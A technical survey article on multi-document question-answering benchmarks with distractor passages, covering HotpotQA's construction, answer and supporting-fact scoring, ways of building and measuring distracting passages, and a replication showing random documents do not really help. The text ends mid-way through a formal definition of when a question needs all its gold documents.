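# Multi-document question answering with distractor documents: testing whether models find the right sources and track where an answer came from

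## The task and how it is scored

Multi-document question answering is a reading test in which a language model receives a question and a set of documents, often paragraphs from an encyclopedia, and has to give a short answer, such as a name, a date, a number, or yes or no. One or more of the documents contain the answer or a fact needed to reach it. These are called gold documents. The rest are distractors, which contain neither, and the model is not told which documents are gold. Many tests also require the model to list its sources, either as whole documents or as single sentences.

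The task imitates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many working systems use. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes RAG as supplying a language model with outside documents when it answers. A retriever searches a large collection and returns a few documents, and a reader answers from them. If the retriever returns ten passages and only two are relevant, the other eight are distractors. In closed-book answering, the model gets no documents and has only what it learned in training. Testers use this as a control to measure how much of a score a model could earn without reading anything.

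A tester can also choose between a fixed set of documents and an open collection. A fixed set always includes the gold documents, so a failure cannot come from a search that missed them. In an open collection, the system has to find them first, perhaps among millions of documents. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) reserves the word "retrieval" for the open case and calls the fixed one "selection". The distinction matters when comparing results, because a high score on ten supplied paragraphs is little evidence of how well the same system would search all of Wikipedia.

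### HotpotQA

HotpotQA is the historical model for these tests, and papers from 2026 still report results on it. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018, *HOTPOTQA*) built its 112,779 questions from English Wikipedia. They wanted multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from two or more places. In a pilot study, they found that people cannot write such questions about just any group of paragraphs, because the paragraphs in most groups have too little in common.

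HotpotQA used the links in the first paragraph of every Wikipedia article to find pairs of related articles. A linked pair usually shares an entity that can serve as a bridge. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to learn that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the first paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that needed both. The collection procedure called for about three quarters of the questions to be of this bridge type. For the rest, workers compared two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as basketball players or mountains. Some comparison questions have yes-or-no answers so that a reader needs both articles. A reader can tell which of two bands is British from one band's article, but needs both articles to tell whether the bands come from the same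 country.

After writing a HotpotQA question, the worker marked the sentences that determine its answer. These sentences, called supporting facts, make it possible to score whether a model found the right evidence as well as whether it answered correctly.

Next came the distractors. For each question Yang and colleagues searched Wikipedia with bigram TF-IDF, using the question itself as the query. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives each bigram a weight that rises with the number of times it occurs in a paragraph and falls with the number of paragraphs in the collection that contain it. In a common form the weight is

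count in the paragraph × log(number of paragraphs ÷ number of paragraphs containing the bigram).

A paragraph ranks high when it shares heavily weighted bigrams with the question, such as a band's name rather than a common pair like "of the". The method compares only wording, so it tends to return paragraphs that sound like the question whether or not they help to answer it. The distractor setting mixes eight of these paragraphs with the two gold ones and shuffles the ten. A few questions have fewer than ten paragraphs. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) reports the full ten for 7,345 of the 7,405 development questions.

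In the second setting, full wiki, the system receives no paragraphs and has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

HotpotQA set aside 18,089 mostly single-paragraph questions as easy. It then trained its own model on parts of the remainder in rotation, and set aside the 56,814 questions that the model answered correctly and with high confidence. The development and test questions come only from what was left, so the published test scores cover only questions that this 2018 model had not answered correctly with high confidence. The 2018 baseline therefore scores lower on them than it would have on a random sample.

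### Scoring the answer

The oldest measure is exact match. The scoring program converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. The answer scores 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference; recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

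F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Malfunkshun", the name of a rock band, and a model answers "the band Malfunkshun". The program drops "the", and one of the two remaining words matches. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Exact match is 0, even though the answer is correct.

This strictness can give acceptable answers a score of zero. In *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined 100 development questions on which their system had an answer F1 of zero. In 24 of them, the system had given an acceptable answer with different wording, such as "Environmental Protection Agency" where the reference had "EPA". In another 9, the reference was wrong. About a third of the sampled zeros were therefore not evidence that the system had answered incorrectly.

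Modern chat models make the problem worse because they answer in sentences. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, on about 1,100 HotpotQA questions. It scored 7.1 on exact match and 26.1 on F1. Its score rose to 84.6 when another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether each answer that failed exact match was still correct.

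An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a verdict. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as its judge for HotpotQA and prints the prompt, which includes sample verdicts about an edition of a Shakespeare play. The accepted answers are "William Shakespeare" and "Roma Gill". The prompt marks "W Shakespeare" as correct and "Roma Shakespeare" as incorrect. Word overlap cannot distinguish these two answers, since each shares one of its two words with an accepted answer and gets an F1 of 0.5.

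Ho and colleagues found that model judges agree with people more closely than exact match or F1 does. They compared scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers that eight open models gave to questions from HotpotQA and three other sets. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.65 for the small Mistral 7B to 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The judges were weakest on occupations, where even the best one's correlation fell to 0.35. For example, when asked what profession two men shared, one model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer. The reference answer was "actor", and the judge accepted the list but the human annotator did not. More recent judges also agree well with people. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual lists rather than reading, the judge GPT-OSS-120B gave the same verdict as human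 graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items produced by GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and its scores were slightly lower than the human ones.

A good judge scores short answers more reliably than exact match or F1. However, its scores are not directly comparable with those metrics, as the Mixtral figures show, and a judge that compares only answers does not assess sources.

### Scoring the sources

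HotpotQA scores the list of supporting facts in the same way as the answer, with sentences in place of words. Precision is the share of the listed sentences that annotators had marked, recall is the share of the marked sentences that the model listed, and exact match requires the two sets to be identical. The joint score then ties the answer to its sources. For each question the program multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls and takes the harmonic mean of the products:

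joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

Joint exact match is 1 only if both the answer and the set of sentences match exactly. The program computes each metric for every question, then averages across questions.

The example at the start of Yang and colleagues' paper shows how an answer is paired with its supporting facts. The task is to name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The two gold paragraphs contain eight numbered sentences. Sentence 1 introduces an album by Malfunkshun. Sentence 2 adds that the album came out after the death of the band's singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone. Sentence 4 introduces Mother Love Bone, sentence 6 names Wood as its frontman,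 and sentence 7 reports that he died days before "Apple" was due. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Sentence 3, which covers the Malfunkshun album's release and mentions another band, Pearl Jam, is not a supporting fact, nor is sentence 5, which gives the years Mother Love Bone was active.

| Answer given | Sentences listed | Answer precision / recall | Fact precision / recall | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
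|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malfunkshun | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.8 | 0.89 | 0 |
| the band Malfunkshun | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0.5 / 1 | 1 / 0.8 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Malfunkshun | 3, 5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearl Jam | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model lists four of the five marked sentences and no others, leaving out sentence 7, so precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and joint F1 is 0.89. Sentence 7 is the only one that mentions "Apple", and without it the list does not show that Wood is the person in the question. The formula gives every marked sentence the same weight, so leaving out sentence 1 instead would also give 0.89, although the name Malfunkshun would then appear nowhere in the cited evidence.

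*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) shows that real systems can get partial credit for citations that don't let a user check the answer. In its leading example, the system answers correctly and cites one supporting fact and one irrelevant sentence, but omits the sentence that contains the answer. Joint F1 is still 0.5. The paper also objects that a system that answers wrongly but cites exactly the sentences that misled it scores zero, even though the citation is informative. Supporting-fact scores measure agreement with annotators about what a correct answer needs, not what the model actually used.

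### The first scores, and how people did

HotpotQA's baseline was a recurrent neural network, typical of reading comprehension models at the time, trained to mark supporting facts as well as to answer. On the distractor test set it reached an answer F1 of 58.99, a supporting-fact F1 of 66.62 and a joint F1 of 41.37. In the full-wiki setting, where a TF-IDF search first had to find ten candidate paragraphs, its answer F1 fell to 34.40 and its joint F1 to 17.85. The HotpotQA paper attributes most of that drop to the difficulty of retrieving both gold paragraphs.

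*HotpotQA* (2018) reports human performance on 1,000 questions chosen at random from the development and test sets. At least three new workers answered each question and marked its supporting facts. The authors then scored the original worker's response against the new response that matched it best. The original workers reached an answer F1 of 91.40, a supporting-fact F1 of 90.04 and a joint F1 of 82.55.

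The workers' answer F1 of 91.40 was 22 points above the baseline's 68.99 on the same sample. Comparing it with the baseline's test-set score of 58.99 would exaggerate the gap to 32 points, because the baseline did better on this sample than on the test set. The sample also gives an early measure of how much distractors hurt the baseline. With the eight distractors removed, its supporting-fact F1 rose from 74.67 to 90.41, level with the workers, while its answer F1 rose only from 68.99 to 74.67.

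Workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers. The original worker's answer matched a new worker's exactly on 83.60% of questions, but their sets of supporting facts matched exactly on only 61.50%. Even when the authors took the best agreement between any worker and the others, the figures were 96.80% for answers and 87.40% for supporting facts. They suggest that choosing supporting facts is more subjective, which seems right, since it is open to argument whether sentence 4 of the Malfunkshun example is strictly needed. Exact match is therefore a harsh measure for supporting facts. A model trained on the annotations may also exceed the workers' figure by learning which sentences annotators tend to mark.

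Later systems closed most of the gap. The graph-based system of Fang and colleagues, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached a joint F1 of 74.21 in December 2019. The best configuration in *Bactrainus*, which uses versions of Llama 3.1 trained separately for choosing evidence and for answering, reached 79.70. The second score probably overstates the system's performance slightly, because it comes from the development set, which Barati and colleagues also used to compare their configurations.

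| System | Questions | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | test set | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| 2018 baseline | 1,000-question sample | 68.99 | 74.67 | 52.37 |
| Crowd workers, 2018 | 1,000-question sample | 91.40 | 90.04 | 82.55 |
| Graph-based system with RoBERTa, 2019 | test set | 82.19 | 88.47 | 74.21 |
| Bactrainus with Llama 3.1, 2025 | development set | 89.01 | 89.63 | 79.70 |

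### Three abilities behind one answer

To do well on the whole task, a model must pick out the right documents, combine what they contain and say where the answer came from. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as the last two rows of the Malfunkshun table show. One model gives the right answer but cites useless sources, and the other cites exactly the right sources but names the wrong band. The first model scores full marks on answer accuracy and the second scores zero, while both score zero on joint F1, so separate scores for answers and sources are needed to see what went wrong.

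A model can answer some questions correctly without reading the documents. Barati and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 closed-book, giving it only the HotpotQA questions. The 70B version reached an answer F1 of 41.85, and the 8B version reached 29.76. Some questions can also be answered from a single paragraph, so a right answer to one of them does not show that the model combined information from several paragraphs.

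Models also give right answers with faulty evidence. On the test set, the 2018 baseline gave the exact answer to 45.46% of questions, but it also gave the exact set of supporting facts for only 12.04%, or roughly one right answer in four. Among the crowd workers the proportion was about five in eight, so ordinary disagreement over which sentences count explains part of the shortfall, but much of it has other causes. *Compiled Memory* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which had an answer F1 of 78.07 and a supporting-fact F1 of 60.01. Its answer and full set of facts were both exact on 19.67% of questions. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), the system's most frequent error on HotpotQA was to state the correct finding but attribute it to the wrong paragraph title.

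A model can also cite the right documents and still answer incorrectly. Faizan and Alharthi ran the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all 7,405 development questions and asked it to cite its sources. It answered 53.53% of them correctly, and its citations averaged an F1 of 71.55% against the titles of the gold paragraphs. Even if every correct answer had come with perfect citations, those questions could have contributed only 53.53 points to the citation average, so at least 18 points must come from questions marked wrong. Simple string matching doubtless marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently, but the model had often found the documents and failed at a later step.

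A tester can locate a failure by running the stages separately. In *XHotpotQA*, Barati and colleagues define three tasks: a reader answers from the supporting facts alone, a selector picks the supporting facts out of all the candidates, and a full system does both. In the *Bactrainus* experiments, Llama 3.1 70B, without special training, had an answer F1 of 58.61 when it received all the candidate paragraphs. That score alone could mean that the model reasons badly or that it reads the wrong paragraphs. Given only the supporting facts, the same model reached 80.04, so adding the rest of the text lowered the score by about 21 points. The remaining 20 points below a perfect score have other causes, including faulty reasoning, awkward phrasing and errors in the reference answers. The selectors that Barati and colleagues trained on HotpotQA chose the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 98.24, but the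 best of them, working from its own choice of paragraphs, named the exact set of supporting sentences for only 65.93% of questions.

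## What counts as a distractor and how distractors are made

HotpotQA's distractors are the paragraphs that a keyword search returned, excluding the gold paragraphs needed to answer the question. In tests of this kind, the distractors for a question about someone's birthday can range from an unrelated article about phone software to one that gives the birthday of the wrong family member. Models ignore some kinds of distractors far more easily than others, so a benchmark's scores depend on which kind its builders chose.

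### Kinds of distractor

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) illustrates several kinds of misleading document with the question of which building is the world's tallest. The table extends this example to the other kinds that benchmark builders use.

| Kind of passage | Example |
|---|---|
| Gold document | The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world. |
| Unrelated text | Tomatoes need full sun. |
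| Same topic, no answer | The tallest building in the world opened in 2010. |
| Same topic, different subject | Taipei 101 is the tallest building in Taiwan. |
| Wrong answer, hedged | Taipei 101 may be the tallest building in the world. |
| Wrong answer, negated | It is a mistake to call Taipei 101 the tallest building in the world. |
| Wrong answer, hypothetical | Without the Burj Khalifa, Taipei 101 would have kept the title in 2010. |
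| Outdated fact, with its date | In 2005 the tallest building in the world was Taipei 101. |
| Conflicting document | Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world. |

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, drew unrelated text at random from 21 million Wikipedia passages. Their example of same-topic text is a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse, when the model has to find the colour of her husband Napoleon's horse. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, generated hedged, negated and hypothetical passages, which name a wrong answer without asserting it.

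A conflicting document states, as fact, a different answer to the same question about the same subject and time. The last two rows of the table differ only in the date. A 2005 web page containing the undated sentence would conflict with the gold document, even though the sentence was true when written.

Some benchmarks deliberately place documents on this line. The generator in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) writes near-duplicates that keep the topic and entities of a real source but change at least one key fact or sign of reliability. In one type, the "recency trap", an incorrect or second-hand claim carries a later publication date, so it looks like an update. The builders keep a document only if it comes with a record of what changed and of the date, authority or source type that lets a reader reject it. They would discard a blog post about ticket sales for the right tournament,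 because it does not affect the evidence for the answer. If the altered fact is the answer, the near-duplicate is a conflicting document, even though the benchmark calls it a distractor.

The label matters because the two kinds of text have very different effects. In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added one kind of text at a time to the gold passages for questions from seven datasets. Same-topic text without the answer lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.8 points for Qwen2 7B. Text supporting a wrong answer lowered it by 41.0 and 52.5 points. The test was multiple choice, and the options were the right answer, two wrong answers and "Uncertain". This format probably understates the harm from same-topic text, because the text may mislead the model toward a name that isn't among the options. Even so, if a benchmark mixes a few conflicting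 documents into its distractors, most of its difficulty could come from them.

Researchers use "negation" to mean two different things. The negated passages of Amiraz and colleagues deny a wrong answer, while those of Won and colleagues deny the right one, as in "The Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world", which gives the model the correct name again. When Won and colleagues changed one document in sets for 327 questions, a conflicting document lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 24.5%, while a negated right answer raised it to 54.7%, so an average over both kinds would hide the drop. They attribute the rise to models matching words and relying on memory instead of reading closely.

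### Ways of making them

The cheapest method is to search with the question, throw out the passages that contain the answer and keep the highest-ranked of the rest. Keyword methods such as the TF-IDF search behind HotpotQA, or its widely used relative BM25, find passages that share words with the question. Embedding search can also find passages that express similar things in other words. It uses an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. One encoder converts the question q and another, or the same one, converts each passage d. The search then ranks passages by the dot product of the two vectors:

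similarity(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_D(d)

A reranker can then reorder the top results. This slower model reads the question and a passage together, so it can score their match more precisely than a comparison of two separately computed vectors can.

Testers can get random distractors by drawing passages from the whole collection or by borrowing them from other questions. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) varied only the kind of distractor. They gave each of 500 trivia questions up to five evidence passages and five distractors. In one version, the distractors were evidence for other questions, and in the other they were generated passages supporting a plausible wrong answer.

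Ordinary search has a weakness as a source of hard negatives, which is that the passages closest to a question often contain its answer. Amiraz and colleagues tried to steer the search away from them with answer-skewed retrieval. They take the vector of the question, subtract the vector of the correct answer a, and search with the result:

E_sub(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ E_D(a)

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", the subtraction should favour passages about the song or its singer, Willie Nelson, over passages about the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. With λ = 2, the results drifted off topic, and with λ = 0.5 they almost matched those of ordinary search, so Amiraz and colleagues settled on λ = 1. They also tried removing only the part of the question vector that points in the answer vector's direction.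 The two versions gave similar results, but the researchers kept plain subtraction because its passage was more often the most distracting one found by any method.

Search can only return what is in the collection, and a small collection may hold only one document on a topic. A language model can instead write distractors for any question. Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractor, giving it a few examples of each. One type is on the same topic as the question but doesn't contain the answer. The other three contain a wrong answer in hypothetical, negated or hedged form.

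A real search might never return generated passages, so Won and colleagues checked theirs by mixing them with retrieved passages and running a reranker on all of them together. On medical questions, their conflicting passages ranked about second among 24 on average, ahead of the gold passages, which averaged 3.7. Passages that moved the subject elsewhere ranked lower on one general set, averaging 6.7 among 8, so a system that reads only the top few results would seldom see them.

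### Distractors that turn out to contain the answer

A supposed distractor that contains the answer is called a false negative. The term comes from research on training retrievers, where a "negative" is a passage the retriever should learn to rank low. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) describes false negatives as a by-product of looking for hard negatives, because a search for the closest wrong passages also finds right ones that nobody labelled. *ARHN* (2026) traces them to incomplete annotation and to pooling, in which annotators judge only the passages an earlier search retrieved and all others count as irrelevant by default.

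Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, looked for false negatives in a widely used collection of retriever training data. GPT-4o-mini read every question with its gold passages and hard negatives and flagged suspected false negatives, which GPT-4o, a stronger but more expensive model, then checked. For HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini flagged 11,268 of 84,516 training questions, and GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative in 4,756, or 5.6%. For Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, the confirmed share was 33%, partly because its data had about 98 hard negatives per question and HotpotQA's had 20. The negatives came from a separate search for training data, so the 5.6% is not the error rate of the paragraphs in HotpotQA's own distractor setting.

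A false negative is a passage treated as a distractor even though it contains the answer. In retriever training, it penalises the model for a correct judgement. In a reading test, it makes the question easier by giving the model a second place to find the answer. It also makes the source score unfair, because a model that cites the passage loses marks for citing real evidence.

Without the correct answer, a builder has to rely on indirect signs, for example by discarding any candidate whose search score is too close to a gold passage's. This also removes the best hard negatives. Question-answering benchmarks have reference answers, so their builders can check candidates more directly.

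The simplest way to check that a candidate distractor doesn't contain the answer is to search it for the answer string. This misses paraphrases, and it rejects passages that mention the same name or year for another reason. An entailment check, which uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, can catch the paraphrases. Amiraz and colleagues gave such a model the passage as the premise and "the answer to [question] is [answer]" as the hypothesis. They excluded a passage if the model classified the hypothesis as following from the passage, or if the passage contained the answer string.

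A leak check tests whether a candidate distractor contains the answer by having a language model attempt the question from that document alone. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) gave the model titles and abstracts, then used a second call to compare its answer with the reference answer. This step would miss an answer deep in the body of a document, and they also added a string check and a manual review.

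Passages that mention the answer string without supporting the answer seem to do little harm if they are left in the document set. Won and colleagues added up to three of them to the usual five documents, and their system's accuracy changed by at most 1.8 points on two datasets. That system was specially trained to answer or abstain, so a model without this training might be affected more.

These checks are not enough for multi-hop questions. In the Malfunkshun example, a second article naming Andrew Wood as the singer of Mother Love Bone would pass all of them, because it neither contains "Malfunkshun" nor lets a reader infer that answer. But it would still supply a fact needed to reach the answer. To catch such passages, a builder has to check for every supporting fact as well as the final answer.

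### The distracting effect

All of these methods sort passages into kinds, but passages of the same kind can differ greatly in how much they mislead. Amiraz and colleagues therefore proposed a score for the individual passage. They give a model the question and one irrelevant passage, with instructions to answer only from the passage and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model does not abstain:

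DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 0 means the model will almost certainly treat the passage as unhelpful, and a score near 1 means it will almost certainly answer anyway. The measurement takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text. The program just reads the probability that the reply would begin with the first token, or word piece, of "NO-RESPONSE".

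Amiraz and colleagues computed the score for seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on about 4,700 questions from four datasets. The scores clustered at the extremes. With Llama 3.1 8B, 72% fell below 0.2 or above 0.8. They call passages that score below 0.2 weak distractors and those that score above 0.8 hard distractors.

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and with reranking, those near the top were even more distracting. A better search system filters out more of the obviously irrelevant passages, so those that remain look more like answers. Experiments by Cuconasu and colleagues in 2024 had already suggested this. One distractor from their usual retriever cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%, and one from a retriever trained specifically to reject hard negatives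 cut it to 40.7%. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) later found at least one hard distractor among the top ten results of embedding search for over 60% of questions. Its conclusion describes these distractors as passages that lowered accuracy, but the 60% figure is based on passages with a score above 0.8.

Among the generated kinds, hedged wrong answers were on average the most distracting and same-topic passages the least. Passages found by search and reranking are also about the topic and lack the answer, yet they were among the most distracting of all. The published examples suggest that this is because the retrieved passages match the question more closely than the generated same-topic ones do. For example, one question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). The retrieved distractor reports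 that a later English version began there in September 2007. It has the right series, the right channel and a date, so only the word "first" rules it out, and all seven models gave it a score of 1.0.

Search with reranking found the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions a different method found it. A benchmark made only from search results therefore leaves out some of the hardest distractors.

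#### Agreement between models

Amiraz and colleagues report high rank correlations between different models' scores and conclude that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. The correlations show that models rank passages similarly, but not that the effect is similar in size. For "On the Road Again", the generator wrote that many people incorrectly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage scored 1.0 with Falcon 3 3B and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B. Even with the gold passage also in the prompt, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It correctly answered *Honeysuckle Rose* when the distractor beside the gold passage was replaced with a list of films that used other Willie Nelson songs.

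Which of two passages is more distracting sometimes even depends on the model. One question is when a car first had an airbag, and the reference answer is the 1970s. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a passage about a 1987 Porsche had a distraction score of 1.0, and a passage about airbag patents from the early 1950s had a score of 0. With Llama 3.2 3B, the Porsche passage scored 0.38 and the patent passage 0.69.

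#### Adding a distractor to the gold passage

The score comes from a prompt with no gold passage, but most tests include one. To find out whether the score also applies when the gold passage is present, Amiraz and colleagues used prompts from Natural Questions containing the gold passage and either one weak or one hard distractor. They averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Gold only | Gold + weak distractor | Gold + hard distractor | Drop with hard distractor |
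|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

Every model lost between about 6 and 11 points when given a single hard distractor, and between 0.5 and 5.4 points when given a weak one. The smallest models lost the most, but even the 70B model lost 5.9 points on short factual questions when the prompt contained the answer. The table is good evidence that the score separates harmful passages from harmless ones. Because all seven models are from 2024, it is only weak evidence of how much current models would lose.

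#### What the score counts

The score treats every failure to abstain as distraction, even when the model answers correctly from memory. If a model already knows that "On the Road Again" comes from *Honeysuckle Rose* and says so, the passage gets a high score although it didn't mislead the model. Scores also rise when a model ignores instructions. Amiraz and colleagues found that Falcon 3 3B often answered regardless of what the passage contained, which pushed its scores towards 1.

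They respond to the problem of memory by saying that the score is meant to rank passages for the same question. If the model already knows the answer, all the passages for that question should score higher by a similar amount and stay in the same order. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, although a passage that names the right singer may help the model recall the answer more than one that does not. The defence doesn't cover uses that compare scores across questions, such as the fixed cut-off of 0.8 for a hard distractor or the count of questions that have one in the top ten. Some passages may score above the cut-off only because the question is easy. The experiment with gold passages reduces this concern, since answering from memory would not explain why accuracy falls when a high-scoring passage is added to the gold one.

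The score also measures only one passage at a time. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports cases in which the model answered correctly when given any one of the retrieved passages, but incorrectly when given all of them. It therefore defines a distracting passage as one that misleads the model when included in the set, regardless of its effect alone. This definition is closer to how systems fail, but whether a passage counts as distracting then depends on the other passages and has to be measured again for every new set.

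#### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also used the passages to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used the top search results, and another used the top results after reranking. In the third, half the questions had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones that any method had found, and the other half had only distracting passages.

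The third set gave the 3B model the best overall accuracy on all four datasets. On WebQA, where the questions were unlike those in training, the model reached 49.7%, compared with 42.1% for the better of the other two sets and 41.9% without training. The 8B model gained less. It improved on the best alternative by 2.4 to 2.6 points on three datasets and fell 0.8 points short on the fourth, a difference that was not statistically significant.

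Most of the gain came from questions with no relevant passage in the prompt. On these, the 3B model's WebQA accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.0%. A model can only answer such questions correctly from memory, and the training examples rewarded it for ignoring the misleading passages and doing so. Under the distracting effect measure, these answers would count as failures to abstain, so whether the gain is an improvement depends on whether a system should answer without evidence or decline. When a relevant passage was present, the 8B model did slightly worse than with ordinary training on Natural Questions, at 59.8% against 63.2%.

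### Whether random documents help

Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding documents unrelated to the question can improve accuracy. They tested four small models, including Llama 2 7B and MPT 7B, on questions from Natural Questions. They asked the models for answers of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents did not contain one, and cut off every reply after 15 tokens. With the gold document placed next to the question, adding 14 random documents raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, and adding four raised MPT's from 21.5% to 29.3%. In a more realistic test that added random documents to search results, accuracy rose by up to 35% in relative terms, or about 7 percentage points.

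Adding random documents did not always help. Falcon 7B did worse when they were placed beside the gold document, and so did Llama 2 when the gold document was far from the question. The researchers tentatively suggested that a short prompt can make a model's attention concentrate on too few words, and that extra text prevents this.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original results, then changed the set-up one piece at a time. They found that random documents had appeared to help because of the instructions and the length limit. With only the gold document in the prompt, models often replied "NO-RES" or ran out of tokens before reaching the answer. Llama 3 mostly filled its replies with blanks and fragments of the instruction. Adding random documents made the prompt longer, and longer prompts happened to trigger these failures less often.

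The final version used the chat format the models were trained on, allowed 100 tokens, and dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
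| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, every model did slightly worse with 14 random documents than with none, and every gold-only score was higher than before. The "NO-RES" option mattered a good deal. With the chat format and 100 tokens but the old instruction, Llama 2's score still rose from 54.7% to 68.9% as random documents were added, and about half of its wrong answers with the gold document alone contained "NO-RES". With another wording, which let models reply that they were unsure, adding random documents raised Qwen 2.5's score by 2.2 points and didn't improve the others. The 2024 result is therefore best explained by a fault in the baseline.

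The 2024 paper's other finding, that same-topic documents hurt performance, has held up better. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced it under the original prompt, where one such document again lowered Llama 2's score by about 14 points. They did not repeat that test with the revised prompt, so the same faults may have inflated the figure. Amiraz and colleagues used different instructions and still found a clear loss.

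In later work, unrelated text can slightly help or hurt. It raised average accuracy in Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests by 2.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.1 for Qwen2 7B. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that it hurt five small models without chat training. In their example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is" without a gold document. Adding "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin", while adding "The capital of France is Paris" raised it, apparently by showing what sort of answer was wanted. Attention heads are the components that carry information between words. Blocking about ten of them in each model from reading the unrelated text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to it on four tasks.

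Random documents are therefore close enough to neutral to control for prompt length, as long as the instructions do not put the condition without random documents at a disadvantage.

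## Whether a question really needs several documents

A right answer to a multi-hop question is evidence that a model combined documents only if the model could not have answered with less. Stated exactly, a question needs all of its gold documents when no proper subset of them is enough for the model to answer correctly, and its memory is not enough either. Let G be the gold documents, D the distractors, a the correct answer, and M(Q, X) the answer that model M gives to question Q after reading the documents X. The condition is:

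M(Q, S ∪ D) ≠ a, for every proper subset S of G

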